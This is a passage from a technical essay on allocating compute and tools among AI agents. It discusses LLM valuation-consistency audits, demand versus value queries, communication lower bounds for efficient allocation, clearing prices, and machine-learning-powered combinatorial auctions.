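But the test does not quite refute the model in *Utility Engineering*. Strong stochastic transitivity follows if every option has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise differ. Suppose X has a mean of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 3, while Y and Z have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1. Y beats Z almost always and X beats Y slightly more than half the time, but X beats Z only 64 per cent of the time. This violates the condition even though all three options lie on one scale. A true cycle like the one with the athlete would contradict the model whether or not the noise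 is equal, because the option with the higher mean wins more than half the time in both cases. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise can look like a mixture of orderings. They tested fairly small models, whereas the rate of cycles below 1 per cent was for the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results conflict less than they first appear to.

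### Asking for a price in two ways

Choices between options show how an agent ranks them, but a developer who wants to maximise welfare needs to know how much the agent values each one. Ford and colleagues asked models for amounts directly. Each prompt described a person's preferences in a sentence or two, for example those of a traveller who mainly wants a low fare, and the model estimated what that person would pay. The results therefore show how models judge someone else's willingness to pay, not how much they need compute themselves.

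An item query asks for the most that the person would pay for an item. An offer-pair query gives two items with listed prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. A positive answer means that the second price would have to rise. Under quasi-linear utility, the answers to the item queries determine the answer to the offer-pair query. Suppose flight X costs $200 and flight Y costs $300, and a model's answers to the item queries are $350 for X and $400 for Y. The traveller would then gain $150 from buying X and $100 from buying Y. Y would have to be $50 cheaper to be equally good, so the answer to the offer-pair query should be −50.

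The researchers first found the best-fitting utility, which gave each item one dollar value. They chose the values that minimized the squared error between the answers those values implied and the model's average answers. They made no assumption about how price should depend on travel time, size or rating. The remaining root-mean-square error measured how far the model's average answers were from the best single valuation.

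Even a consistent model would show some error, because 15 answers do not average out all the noise. To allow for this, the researchers simulated a consistent model with equally noisy answers. They shifted the answers to each question so that their average matched the fitted valuation, then resampled them and fitted a new valuation 2,000 times. They rejected consistency if the real error was larger than nearly all the simulated errors.

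Two further tests locate the contradictions. The path test compares an agent's direct answer about offers A and B with the sum of its answers about A and M and about M and B, where M is an intermediate offer. If the agent values M at 20 more than A, and B at 20 more than M, it should value B at 40 more than A. The cross-format test compares an answer about a pair of offers with the answer implied by two item queries, as in the flight example.

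Each of six models answered 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, with 15 repetitions per question, for a total of 4,500 calls per model. Ford and colleagues fitted nine valuations for each model, one for each description of a person. All six models failed the joint test that all nine were consistent. Five failed for every description, and Qwen 3.6 failed for four. The table gives the remaining error as a percentage of typical listed prices, followed by the share of path and cross-format comparisons with a statistically significant discrepancy. The last column shows how often the two formats in the cross-format test significantly favoured opposite offers.

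| Model | Error: flights | Error: apartments | Error: hotels | Path test failed | Cross-format test failed | Preference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
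| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Answers in the two formats often disagreed but seldom reversed which offer was preferred. A low failure rate does not necessarily mean that a model is consistent. Qwen 3.6 failed the fewest comparisons but had the largest error on hotels, and contradictions are harder to detect when a model's answers vary a lot from call to call.

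The hotel figures look much worse than the others, but the three domains are not directly comparable. If every question has the same noise variance *σ*², the expected squared error is

((*Q* − *r*) / *Q*) · *σ*²/*n* + the average of *δ*(*c*)²,

where *Q* is the number of questions, *r* the number of values that the fit can choose independently, and *n* the number of calls per question. More calls reduce only the first term. The number of free values also matters. Each flight valuation had 19 values to fit 38 questions, which leaves plenty of room to absorb contradictions, whereas each hotel valuation had three values for 23 questions. The low errors for flights and apartments may therefore be partly due to this freedom.

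The assumption of quasi-linear utility is also less plausible for the hotel questions. Listed prices were $100, $550 or $1,000 a night, and a traveller on a budget may not treat the last $450 like the first. A model that took this into account would look inconsistent. A model might also treat "the most the person would pay" as a question about normal hotel prices. In either case, the test could miss that the model has a coherent picture of the person. An allocator would still have two different numbers for the same thing and could not tell from the answers alone which to use.

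In a smaller experiment, Ford and colleagues split four changes, two in apartment size and two in travel time, into increasing numbers of steps. For every model, the answers for the steps added up to a total further from the direct answer for the whole change with eight or 16 steps than with two. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap grew from 8.3 per cent of the price to 36.2 per cent. Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to value a large block of processor time by asking about each hour in turn and adding up the answers.

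### Good rankings, bad numbers

Buchanan and Foster's study of portfolio choices shows how a model can rank options well without having stable values for them. They asked 12 models to choose between investments described by expected return and risk. For the seven open-weight models, they read the logits, the scores that a model turns into probabilities for its next token. The gap between the logits for "A" and "B" shows how strongly the model leans towards one answer.

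After the researchers corrected for position, every model always favoured an investment with a higher return and lower risk. Preferences were transitive in at least 95 per cent of the scored triples for every model except Claude 4.5 Haiku, which reached 86 per cent. But adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others changed the relative odds of choosing the original two. The models averaged between 0.12 and 0.92 on an index where 1 means no change. In a single comparison, a score of 0.92 means the odds changed by a factor of about 1.2, and a score of 0.12 means they changed by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not.

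A logit gap isn't measured in money, and a large one may only mean that the comparison was easy. But the random-utility model uses the same information, since it places two options far apart when the agent nearly always picks the same one. If an irrelevant third option changes how often the agent picks each of the other two, it also changes the distance between them on the fitted scale.

An agent's choices can therefore be predicted accurately even if the amounts it gives are inconsistent. In the three-agent example, agent 1 prefers the pair to G, T or nothing, and is indifferent among those three. It would make the same choices between bundles without prices whether it valued the pair at 10 or 13, so a scale fitted to those choices could predict all of them. But the efficient allocation depends on whether agent 1 values the pair at more than 12, because agents 2 and 3 value G and T at 6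 each.

Suppose the pair's productive value is 10, but agent 1 answers 13 under one wording of the question. The developer then gives both resources to agent 1 and loses 2 in welfare, just as when agent 1 exaggerated. If the productive value is instead 13 and the answer is 10, the developer splits the resources and loses 1. A thousand more calls with the same wording would only make the developer more confident in the wrong allocation. A consistency check alone cannot show whether an answer of 13 comes from the wording or from deliberate exaggeration.

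### Allocating with uncertain values

The simplest response is to ask every agent in the same format, so that the developer doesn't compare one agent's answer to the high wording with another's answer to the low one. Whether this leads to the right allocation depends on how the format distorts the answers. If it raises all values by 30 per cent, the three agents report 13, 7.8 and 7.8, and the split still correctly wins by 15.6 to 13. If the format instead adds 3 to every answer, it adds 6 to the total for an allocation that serves two agents but only 3 for one that serves a single agent. A pair worth 14 to agent 1 would then be reported as 17 and lose to the split, which would be reported as 9 + 9 = 18 but is worth only 12. A common format is also less useful on a platform where agents run on different models, because the same question may distort their answers by different amounts.

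Ford and colleagues recommend running their audit on the items that will be at stake, and perhaps choosing a model that does better on it. They also advise checking a model's answers against human judgements where possible. When the bundles are compute and tools, the answers could be checked against measured results instead.

A developer can also record a range, which shows how much the answers disagree. The developer would ask about each bundle in several formats, average the answers within each format, and take the lowest and highest averages, widened a little for sampling error. Agent 1's value for the pair might then be recorded as 10 to 13. Another format could give an answer outside this range, and the productive value could also lie outside it, so the range is not a confidence interval.

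Some allocations are best wherever the true values fall within their ranges. If agents 2 and 3 each valued their resource at 7, the split would be worth 14, while the pair would be worth between 10 and 13 to agent 1, so the developer could stop asking. To compare two allocations, the developer compares the lowest possible total for one with the highest possible total for the other, leaving out any agent that gets the same bundle in both. A fourth agent that gets the same memory either way could value it anywhere from 0 to 100 without affecting the choice.

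If agents 2 and 3 have values of 6 each, splitting the resources between them is worth 12. Giving the pair to agent 1 is worth between 10 and 13, so neither allocation is better across the whole range. One reasonable rule is to minimise the largest possible loss. Splitting loses at most 1, if the pair is worth 13, while giving the pair to agent 1 loses at most 2, if it is worth 10, so the developer should split the resources. With only two allocations, this rule always picks the one with the higher midpoint, here 12 against 11.5. An agent that knows this can raise its midpoint by exaggerating in just one format. The developer may do better to find out whether the pair is worth more than 12 to agent 1, since nothing else about its value affects the decision.

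## Value queries, demand queries and the limits of communication

In the three-agent example, only agent 1's value for the pair was in doubt. With other agents and resources, the developer may not know in advance which value matters, so asking every agent for its whole valuation seems safest. This is easy with two resources, which form only three bundles, but *m* resources form 2ᵐ − 1 nonempty bundles, because each resource can be either in a bundle or out of it. Ten resources form 1,023 bundles and twenty form 1,048,575. If a question and its answer take 500 tokens, asking one agent about every bundle of twenty resources would use about 524 million tokens, even with only one call per question.

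The developer therefore has to choose which questions to ask, and it can use each answer to choose the next one. How much this helps depends on the type of question and the kinds of valuations the agents may have.

### Two kinds of question

A value query asks an agent what a given bundle *S* is worth to it, written *v*(*S*). A demand query gives the agent a list of prices and asks which bundle it wants. Usually there is one price per resource, and a bundle costs the sum of its resources' prices. The agent answers with the bundle for which *v*(*S*) minus its price is highest, or with the empty bundle if every other bundle costs more than it is worth.

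Blumrosen and Nisan (2005), in *On the Computational Power of Iterative Auctions I*, showed that a modest number of demand queries can replace a value query. Suppose values are whole numbers from 0 to 15 and the developer wants to know what the pair is worth to agent 1. The developer makes G free and asks whether agent 1 also wants T at a price of 7.5. Agent 1 accepts, then declines at 11.5, accepts at 9.5 and declines at 10.5, so T adds 10 to the value of G. Four similar questions with T unavailable show that G alone is worth 0, so the pair is worth 10. The method needs one question per resource for each binary digit of the values, so a bundle of twenty resources with values up to 1,023 takes 200 questions.

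Replacing one demand query can take many value queries. In an example that Blumrosen and Nisan use, an agent values every resource at 2, except that one set containing half the resources is worth 2 extra. With twenty resources, this set of ten is worth 22 instead of 20. A second agent, whose valuation the developer already knows, values any bundle at twice its size plus 1. The best allocation gives the special set to the first agent and the rest to the second, for a total welfare of 43, and no other allocation exceeds 41. A single demand query at a price of 2.01 per resource finds the set, because every other bundle costs more than it is worth to the first agent. A developer using value queries may have to ask about all but one of the 184,756 possible sets of ten.

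This comparison is based on the number of questions and leaves out the work of answering them. An agent that knows which ten resources its task needs can answer the demand query immediately, but an agent that has to evaluate the sets one by one is doing the search the developer would otherwise have done. For some valuations, finding the best bundle at given prices is a hard computational problem.

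Convenience is still an argument for demand queries. Babaioff, Dobzinski and Kupfer (2022), in *Simplicity in Auctions Revisited*, mention the argument that people routinely decide what to buy in a grocery store but would struggle to put a value on a particular basket. Something similar may hold for language models, because those Ford and colleagues tested were more consistent about which of two offers was better than about the amounts. But a demand query over twenty resources requires choosing among about a million bundles rather than between two offers.

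Demand queries also have limits. Suppose a developer wants to give an agent the best *k* of *m* tools. If a set's value is the sum of its tools' values, Babaioff and colleagues' randomised procedure finds the best set with an expected number of value and demand queries that grows only as a power of log *m*. They prove that if tools have diminishing returns, any procedure needs exponentially many queries, even if it can use both types. In *Exponential communication inefficiency of demand queries*, Nisan and Segal (2005) constructed a class of valuations for which two agents can find an efficient allocation by exchanging a number of bits proportional to *m*. With demand queries alone, it takes exponentially many queries just to guarantee more welfare than giving everything to one agent. A developer who knows how its agents' values are structured may therefore do much better with a query designed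 for that structure.

### Raising prices until the market clears

Demand queries work well in the three-agent example. Suppose the developer posts a price of 4 each for G and T. Agent 1 wants the pair, which costs 8 and is worth 10 to it. Agent 2 wants G and agent 3 wants T, each for a gain of 2. Two agents want each resource, so the developer raises the prices. At 5.5 each, the pair costs 11 and agent 1 wants nothing, while agent 2 still wants G and agent 3 still wants T. Each resource then has exactly one taker, so the prices clear the market.

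The resulting allocation is efficient, as we can show from the prices. No agent values a bundle at more than its price plus the largest gain that agent can get at those prices. The largest gains here are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the two prices add up to 11, so no allocation can have a welfare above 12. Giving G to agent 2 and T to agent 3 achieves exactly 12. The same reasoning applies whenever every agent gets a bundle it wants most at the posted prices and every resource with a positive price is allocated.

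The developer reached this result after learning only that the pair is worth between 8 and 11 to agent 1. If it had been worth 13, agent 1 would still have wanted the pair at 5.5 each, and at 6.2 each it would have been the only agent that still wanted anything. Raising the prices therefore tests whether the pair is worth more than 12 to agent 1, as long as the agents answer honestly.

### A lower bound for every protocol

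Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that no procedure of this kind can always find an efficient allocation with few questions. If agents can have any valuation in which additional resources never reduce a bundle's value, every protocol that always finds an efficient allocation needs a message space of dimension at least 2ᵐ − 1, where m is the number of resources. Roughly, this means that in the worst case the agents must transmit 2ᵐ − 1 real numbers, as many as it takes to describe one agent's valuation in full. With two agents, that many numbers are also enough, because one agent can report its whole valuation and the other can then work out the best split.

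The proof pairs each valuation with an opposite. Scale the values so that all the resources together are worth 1, and define the dual of *v* as

*v*\*(*S*) = 1 − *v*(everything except *S*).

If one agent has valuation *v* and receives *S*, and another has *v*\* and receives the rest, the second agent values its bundle at 1 − *v*(*S*), so total welfare is 1 however they split the resources.

In an example with four resources, a, b, c and d, a single resource is worth 0, any three or all four are worth 1, and each of the six pairs may be worth either 0 or 1. This gives 2⁶ = 64 possible valuations. The valuation *v* assigns 1 to the pairs ab and ac and 0 to the other pairs, and *w* differs only in assigning 0 to ac. The table shows every way to give each agent two resources. Its last two columns show total welfare when one agent has *v* and the other *w*\*, and when one has *w* and the other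 *v*\*.

| Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | *v* | *v*\* | *w* | *w*\* | *v* + *w*\* | *w* + *v*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | cd | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ac | bd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| ad | bc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bc | ad | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bd | ac | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cd | ab | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a protocol produced the same messages for the valuations *v* and *v*\* as for *w* and *w*\*. Each agent decides what to send from its own valuation and the messages so far, so the messages would also be the same if agent 1 had *v* and agent 2 had *w*\*, or if agent 1 had *w* and agent 2 had *v*\*. The protocol would then have to choose the same allocation in both mixed cases. But with *v* and *w*\* the only efficient allocation is ac for agent 1 and bd for agent 2, which is worth 2, and with *w* and *v*\* that allocation is worth 0, the lowest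 possible value. So the messages for the two original pairs must differ. This holds for any two of the 64 valuations, and a protocol needs at least six bits to produce 64 different sequences of messages.

The six bits correspond to the six pairs. In general, this argument gives a bound of one bit for each bundle that contains half the resources, which is 252 bits for ten resources, 184,756 for twenty and about 138 billion for forty. When values can be any real number, pairing valuations with their duals in the same way gives the bound of 2ᵐ − 1 numbers.

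A message of 184,756 bits is small for a computer, about 23 kilobytes. With twenty resources, working out the values takes an agent more computation than sending them, especially if each value takes a model call. With forty resources, the agent would have to send 17 gigabytes even if it already knew all the values.

The bound covers every type of question and any number of rounds, and it holds for honest agents with unlimited computing power. Giving agents a reason to be honest can require still more communication. The bound also holds when somebody already knows the best allocation and only has to prove that it is best. Nisan and Segal show that any such proof must reveal prices that support the allocation, where each agent may face its own price for every bundle. When one agent has valuation *v* and the other has *v*\*, every allocation has the same total value, and the only prices that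 work are the agents' own values, up to a constant, so the prices contain as much information as the valuation.

But this result is for the worst case. Nisan and Segal also construct random valuations for which average communication grows exponentially, though they do not claim that the valuations are realistic. Maruo and Kashima (2024), in *Efficient Preference Elicitation in Iterative Combinatorial Auctions with Many Participants*, point out that methods which learn valuations from a few answers can still work well in practice.

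Accepting a slightly worse allocation does not avoid the problem either. In the table, the efficient allocation for *v* and *w*\* is worth 2 and all the others are worth 1. A protocol that guarantees more than half the best possible welfare must find the efficient one, which takes just as many bits. Guaranteeing exactly half with two agents takes only two numbers. The developer asks each agent what all the resources together are worth to it, then gives them all to the agent with the higher answer. With *n* agents, the same rule guarantees 1/*n*.

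Nisan and Segal have a separate lower bound on the communication needed to guarantee more than 1/*n* of the best welfare for *n* agents, but it is informative only when resources far outnumber agents. For three agents and twenty resources, the bound is less than one bit. A developer with three agents thus knows that guaranteeing more than half of the best welfare can require a great deal of communication, but the bound does not rule out a protocol that guarantees, say, 40 per cent with little communication.

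### Valuations that need fewer questions

The bound depends on allowing agents almost any valuation, so a developer who can rule some out may need to ask much less. The table uses three common restrictions. Valuations are subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. They are submodular if a resource never adds more to a larger bundle than to a smaller one inside it, the usual meaning of diminishing returns. They satisfy gross substitutes if raising some prices never makes an agent want less of a resource whose price has stayed the same. Each condition is stricter than the one before. The last row instead concerns interchangeable units, such as hours on identical processors.

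| Valuations | Fewest numbers for exact efficiency with 20 resources | Share of best welfare that a manageable number of questions can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,048,575 | 1/*n* or 1/(4√*m*), whichever is larger |
| Subadditive | 184,755 | 50% |
| Submodular | 184,755 | 63% |
| Gross substitutes | 20 | 100% |
| Any, but for identical units | 20 | 100% |

The numbers in the middle column are minimums, and finding the efficient allocation may take more. In the last column, "manageable" means that the number of questions grows as a fixed power of the numbers of agents and resources instead of doubling with each resource. The guarantees in the first three rows come from Blumrosen and Nisan's survey and are achieved with demand queries. For submodular valuations, researchers have since used demand queries to improve slightly on 63 per cent and have proved that value queries alone cannot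 exceed it.

In the procedure behind the first row, each agent names the bundle it values most per resource. The agent with the highest value per resource receives its bundle and leaves, and the others repeat this with the remaining resources. At the end, the developer checks whether giving everything to one agent would have been better. In the three-agent example, the pair is worth 5 per resource to agent 1, while G and T are worth 6 each to agents 2 and 3. The procedure gives agents 2 and 3 one resource each, which achieves the maximum welfare of 12.

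But its general guarantee is weak. For twenty resources, 1/(4√*m*) is less than 6 per cent, so with three agents the procedure guarantees only a third of the maximum total value, which the developer could also get by giving everything to one of them. No protocol with a manageable number of questions can do much better than 1/√*m* when there are many agents and resources. With only value queries, the developer can guarantee at most roughly (log *m*)/*m*.

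With submodular valuations, a developer can use value queries to get at least half the best welfare by giving each resource in turn to the agent to which it adds the most value, given what that agent already holds. For three agents and twenty resources, this takes 60 reports of added value. But the guarantee fails if the developer is wrong about diminishing returns. Suppose one agent values a pair of resources at 300 and each alone at 0, while another values either one, or both together, at 2. The first resource goes to the second agent, the remaining resource then adds nothing for either agent, and welfare is 2 instead of 300.

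Valuations are easier to communicate when units are identical, as tokens are, because an agent cares only about how many it gets. It can describe its valuation with one number per quantity, even if the first units are complements. For example, it can report that 1,199 tokens are worthless to it and 1,200 are not. If approximate efficiency is good enough, it can report less. An agent that rounds its values to the nearest twentieth of what the full supply is worth to it needs to report only the quantities, at most 20 of them, at which the rounded value rises. With 1,000 units, that takes about 200 bits, compared with 1,000 numbers for an exact description. Nisan and Segal show that rounding in this way can bring welfare within any chosen percentage of the maximum, with communication that grows only as the logarithm of the number of units.

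An agent may also be able to work in only a few configurations, such as a large GPU with one tool or two small GPUs with another. Blumrosen and Nisan cite an auction that finds the efficient allocation for such agents with a manageable number of queries, but it needs to quote separate prices for bundles. With prices only for single resources, some valuations of this kind require exponentially many queries, even when each agent cares about just √*m* bundles.

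### When single prices are enough

If all agents' valuations satisfy gross substitutes, clearing prices for single resources always exist. A developer can approach them by starting with low prices and raising the price of any resource that too many agents want. This works because, under gross substitutes, an agent won't drop a resource merely because another has become more expensive, so the developer isn't left with resources that nobody wants at the raised prices.

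*Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (Goldberg, Lock and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2020) studies the version of this condition for several units of each good, which also requires that an agent never wants more units in total after prices rise. It shows that value queries can then replace a demand query, and that the number needed grows only roughly as the cube of the number of goods. The hidden set of ten resources could not arise under this condition, so demand queries lose their large advantage.

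Agent 1 in the three-agent example violates gross substitutes. When G and T each cost 4, it wants both, but if the price of T rises to 7, it drops both, even though the price of G has not changed. The market still cleared, with G and T each priced at 5.5. The gross substitutes condition guarantees that clearing prices exist, but they may also exist for a particular group of agents that doesn't satisfy it.

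Other groups of agents have no clearing prices. Suppose one agent values a pair of resources at 3 and either resource alone at 0, while another values either resource at 2 and gains nothing from a second. The efficient allocation gives the pair to the first agent, for a welfare of 3. The second agent will want a resource unless each is priced at 2 or more. But the pair then costs at least 4, which is more than it is worth to the first agent. Clearing prices can support only an efficient allocation, and this is the only one, so no clearing prices exist.

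A developer who searches for such prices will keep adjusting them without success. At 1.4 each, the first agent wants both resources and the second wants one of them. At 1.6 each, the first agent wants neither and the second takes one, say G, so nobody wants T. If the developer then cuts T to 1.3, the pair costs 2.9 and the first agent wants it again, but the second agent now prefers T to G. If the developer instead stops at 1.6 each and gives the second agent G, welfare is 2 instead of 3. No single price could balance the token budget of 1,500 for the same reason.

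Nisan and Segal use linear programming to explain a general test for whether clearing prices for single resources exist. The test allows agents to receive fractions of bundles, with proportional value, as long as no agent's fractions add up to more than one and no resource is used more than once in total. Clearing prices exist exactly when no fractional allocation has higher welfare than the best real allocation. In this example, the first agent can receive half of the pair, worth 1.5, and the second agent can receive half of "G alone" and half of "T alone", worth 1 each. The total is 3.5, which no real allocation achieves.

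The developer can run this test without knowing the agents' valuations. The developer proposes a price for each resource and a target gain for each agent, then asks each agent which bundle it wants at those prices. If an agent would gain more than its target from that bundle, its answer rules out the proposal and indicates how to adjust it. Blumrosen and Nisan show that, with a suitable method of choosing proposals, the developer can find the best fractional value using a manageable number of demand queries, even though there are exponentially many possible bundles.

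Where single prices fail, the developer can price bundles separately for each agent. It could charge the first agent 2.5 for the pair and 0 for either resource alone, and charge the second agent 2 for any bundle. The first agent then wants the pair, the second gains nothing from buying, and selling the pair to the first agent brings in the most revenue. But this requires up to 2ᵐ − 1 prices for each agent, and the lower bound implies that no shorter list of prices is enough in the worst case.

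### Pipelines whose stages need each other

Complements of this kind are common in AI services because one stage often needs the output of another. An inference service may need processed camera images, which need computing power near the camera. In *Real-Time AI Service Economy*, Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026) represent these needs as a graph with an arrow from each service to those that depend on it. They ask which graphs allow prices to allocate capacity.

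The favourable cases are trees and series-parallel graphs, which are built by repeatedly joining parts end to end or side by side. In a tree, each capacity limit applies to a group of final services, and any two groups are either separate or one inside the other. A developer can then efficiently find the best allocation of capacity. When dependencies cut across branches, groups can partly overlap. Finding the best allocation may then become intractable, and clearing prices may not exist.

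Resources can be complements even when a task's graph is simple. Agent 1's task is a pipeline with just two stages, compiling and testing, yet G and T are complements for it. Lovén and colleagues address this with an intermediary, called an integrator, that combines the resources for a whole path into a ready-made "slice". They prove that valuations over slices satisfy gross substitutes if each task needs at most one slice, the value of one task does not depend on another, and each slice's speed and quality stay fixed while the market clears. They note that a shared budget or token cap would break the second condition. This seriously limits the result for agents that spread one token allowance over many tasks.

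Lovén and colleagues give the example of a city-monitoring agent that uses one slice to extract features from video and another to run a model on those features. They describe the two slices as substitutes, but an agent that had to buy them separately would need both, so the slices would be complements, like G and T. The argument works only if the integrator draws the boundary so that a single slice covers everything the task needs.

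Combining resources into slices can also reduce welfare. When one agent values the pair at 3 and another values either resource at 2, selling G and T as a single slice solves the problem, because any price between 2 and 3 gives it to the first agent. In the three-agent example, the same slice would go to agent 1 and yield a welfare of 10, while selling G and T separately yields 12. Clearing prices for slices guarantee the best allocation of the slices on offer, which may be worse than the best allocation of the resources inside them.

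Lovén and colleagues also simulated these markets in 1,620 runs, with 50 agents as the default. Under heavy load, a tree-shaped system had steady prices and dropped 49 per cent of tasks, while a system with cross-cutting dependencies had fluctuating prices and dropped 99.8 per cent. The cross-cutting system became unstable at between 20 and 30 agents, while the tree remained stable up to 60, the largest number tested. Prices can fluctuate even when clearing prices exist. This happened under heavy load in the series-parallel system, where the theory guarantees clearing prices, because the price-adjustment procedure failed to find them near full capacity.

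Adding integrators reduced price volatility by 70 to 75 per cent, but most of the reduction came from smoothing prices with a moving average. In a series-parallel system with 60 agents under heavy load, volatility fell from 0.34 to 0.10 with the full design, and to 0.097 with smoothing but without the integrators' efficiency gains. The efficiency gains mattered more for speed, cutting delay from 315 to 181 milliseconds. In all these runs, agents were assumed to report their values truthfully, and a rule that ranked tasks by value without using prices came within 1 per cent of the market's welfare.

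## Ways to ask fewer questions

In the worst case, finding the best allocation takes an enormous number of questions, but most values don't affect the decision. If the developer knows that giving G to agent 2 and T to agent 3 is worth 12, it doesn't need to know exactly how far below 12 each alternative is.

### Asking only what could change the allocation

*Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions* (Hudson and Sandholm, 2002) tests a procedure built on this idea. For each agent and bundle, the developer records the lowest and highest values that fit the answers so far. Since extra resources never reduce a bundle's value, an answer about one bundle also limits the possible values of others. For example, if the pair is worth 6 to agent 2, G alone is worth at most 6 to it. The developer also lists every possible allocation and crosses one out when another is certain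 to be at least as good. The developer stops asking questions when only one allocation is left or all the remaining ones are certain to be equally good.

In the three-agent example, there are nine possible allocations and nine values to ask about.

| Question | Answer | Allocations left |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pair worth to agents 1, 2 and 3? | 10, 6 and 6 | 7 |
| What is G worth to agent 2? | 6 | 6 |
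| What is T worth to agent 3? | 6 | 3 |
| What is G worth to agent 1? | 0 | 2 |
| What is T worth to agent 1? | 0 | 1 |

This takes seven value queries, the fewest possible. The developer never asks what T is worth to agent 2 or what G is worth to agent 3, because neither value can exceed 6 and so swapping the two agents' resources can't beat 12. Agent 1's answers could also be much vaguer, since the developer only needs to know that the pair is worth at most 12 to agent 1 and each resource alone at most 6.

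The savings grow with the number of resources. For two agents and ten resources, the procedure needed an average of 361 of the 2,046 possible values, about 18 per cent, and the percentage was still falling as Hudson and Sandholm added resources. They chose each question at random from the bundles that an agent would receive in at least one surviving allocation. When they chose at random from all bundles, they had to ask for nearly every value. When they asked about the bundle that appeared in the most surviving allocations, they needed between about half of the values and all of them, depending on how they broke ties.

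They also let agents give rough bounds and refine them only on request. In their model of effort, an agent that does a fifth of the work needed for an exact lower bound gets a bound at 45 per cent of the true value. With two agents and eight resources, finding the best allocation took 230 units of work on average, compared with 1,020 to compute every bound exactly. Alternating these requests with questions about which of two bundles an agent prefers, which took a tenth of a unit of work each, reduced the total to 172.

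These averages come from ten sets of random valuations per setting, and the simulated agents always answered truthfully and consistently. The procedure also has to keep track of all the allocations. Three agents can share twenty resources in about 3.5 billion ways, so the developer may run out of memory before the number of questions becomes a problem.

### Learning a valuation as a short list

Hudson and Sandholm assumed almost nothing about what valuations look like, but some valuations can be described very briefly. An XOR bid is a list of bundles with a value for each. Any other bundle is worth as much as the most valuable listed bundle inside it. Agent 1's list has only the pair at 10, and agent 2's has only G at 6. The listed bundles correspond to a logical formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which joins alternatives with "or", as in "a large GPU and one tool, or two small GPUs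 and another tool". But an agent that adds up separate values for twenty tools needs an entry for each of the 1,048,575 bundles.

A developer can learn an agent's list of bundles and their values by proposing a list and letting the agent correct it. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) describes such a procedure, adapted from Lahaie and Parkes. A program called a proxy keeps a list for each agent that starts empty. The auctioneer computes the best allocation for the current lists and sets each agent's price for any bundle to its value according to that agent's list. If the list is right, no bundle offers the agent a gain at these prices, so an agent that prefers a different bundle has found one that its list undervalues. The proxy asks what this bundle is worth, then tries removing each resource in turn, leaving it out if the value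 stays the same. It adds the reduced bundle to the list, and the auctioneer computes a new allocation. The auction ends when no agent prefers a different bundle.

In the three-agent example, everything is free at first, so agent 2 might ask for both G and T. It values the pair at 6, G alone at 6, and T alone at 0, so the proxy lists G at 6. Once each agent has corrected its list, the auctioneer gives G to agent 2 and T to agent 3, and no agent objects. With only two resources, this takes more questions than the earlier procedure. But if there were twenty resources and agent 1 still needed only G and T, one counterexample and about twenty value queries would reveal its entire valuation.

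The method depends on checking whether two answers are equal, which is risky with language models. If an agent reports a value of 11 for a bundle and 9 for the same bundle without a useless tool, the proxy will keep the tool. The developer can have the proxy ignore small differences, but it may then drop slightly useful resources.

### Predicting the answers

A developer can also fit a statistical model to each agent's answers and use it to predict the rest. *Machine Learning-powered Iterative Combinatorial Auctions* (2019) starts with a few random value queries and trains a model for each bidder. The auctioneer computes the allocation that would be best if the models were right, asks each bidder what its bundle in that allocation is worth, then retrains the models and repeats. *Portfolio Preference Elicitation in Institutional Crossing Markets* (2026) points out that a model can choose the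 questions while the final allocation still depends only on what bidders reported. A poor model then wastes questions, but the auctioneer never awards a bundle based on a predicted value.

People find it hard to put a value on an arbitrary bundle, so *Machine Learning-Powered Combinatorial Clock Auction* (2023) uses only demand queries. In *Prices, Bids, Values* (2024), Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues prove that in some cases no number of demand queries achieves more than slightly over half of the best possible welfare, even if bidders also report exact values for every bundle they asked for. Their auction, MLHCA, starts with 40 demand queries, which direct it to bundles that bidders care about, and then asks up to 60 value queries. The table shows the average percentage of the best possible welfare that each design lost in four simulated spectrum markets, with a limit of 100 queries per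 bidder.

| Market | MLHCA (both types) | BOCA (learned value queries) | ML-CCA (learned demand queries) | Standard clock auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSVM | 0.00 | not reported | 1.77 | 9.60 |
| LSVM | 0.04 | 0.39 | 8.36 | 17.44 |
| SRVM | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| MRVM | 4.81 | 7.77 | 6.94 | 7.53 |

MRVM, which simulates Canada's 2014 spectrum auction, is the most realistic of the four and the only one in which MLHCA lost a noticeable amount.

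Switching from demand queries to value queries can lower welfare. Suppose the developer has posted prices of 4 each for G and T, and all three agents asked for what they need. The developer then knows only that the pair is worth at least 8 to agent 1, and that G and T are worth at least 4 each to agents 2 and 3. Suppose it breaks this tie correctly by splitting the resources. If it then asks agent 1 for the pair's exact value and the answer is 10, the pair looks better than the split, which is only known to be worth at least 8. The developer gives agent 1 the pair, and welfare falls from 12 to 10. Soumalias and colleagues avoid this by first asking every bidder for the exact value of the bundle it would currently get. Agents 2 and 3 would answer 6 each, and the split would win. Without this step, efficiency in MRVM fell by 7.3 percentage points at the switch, and the auction needed 20 more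 value queries to recover.

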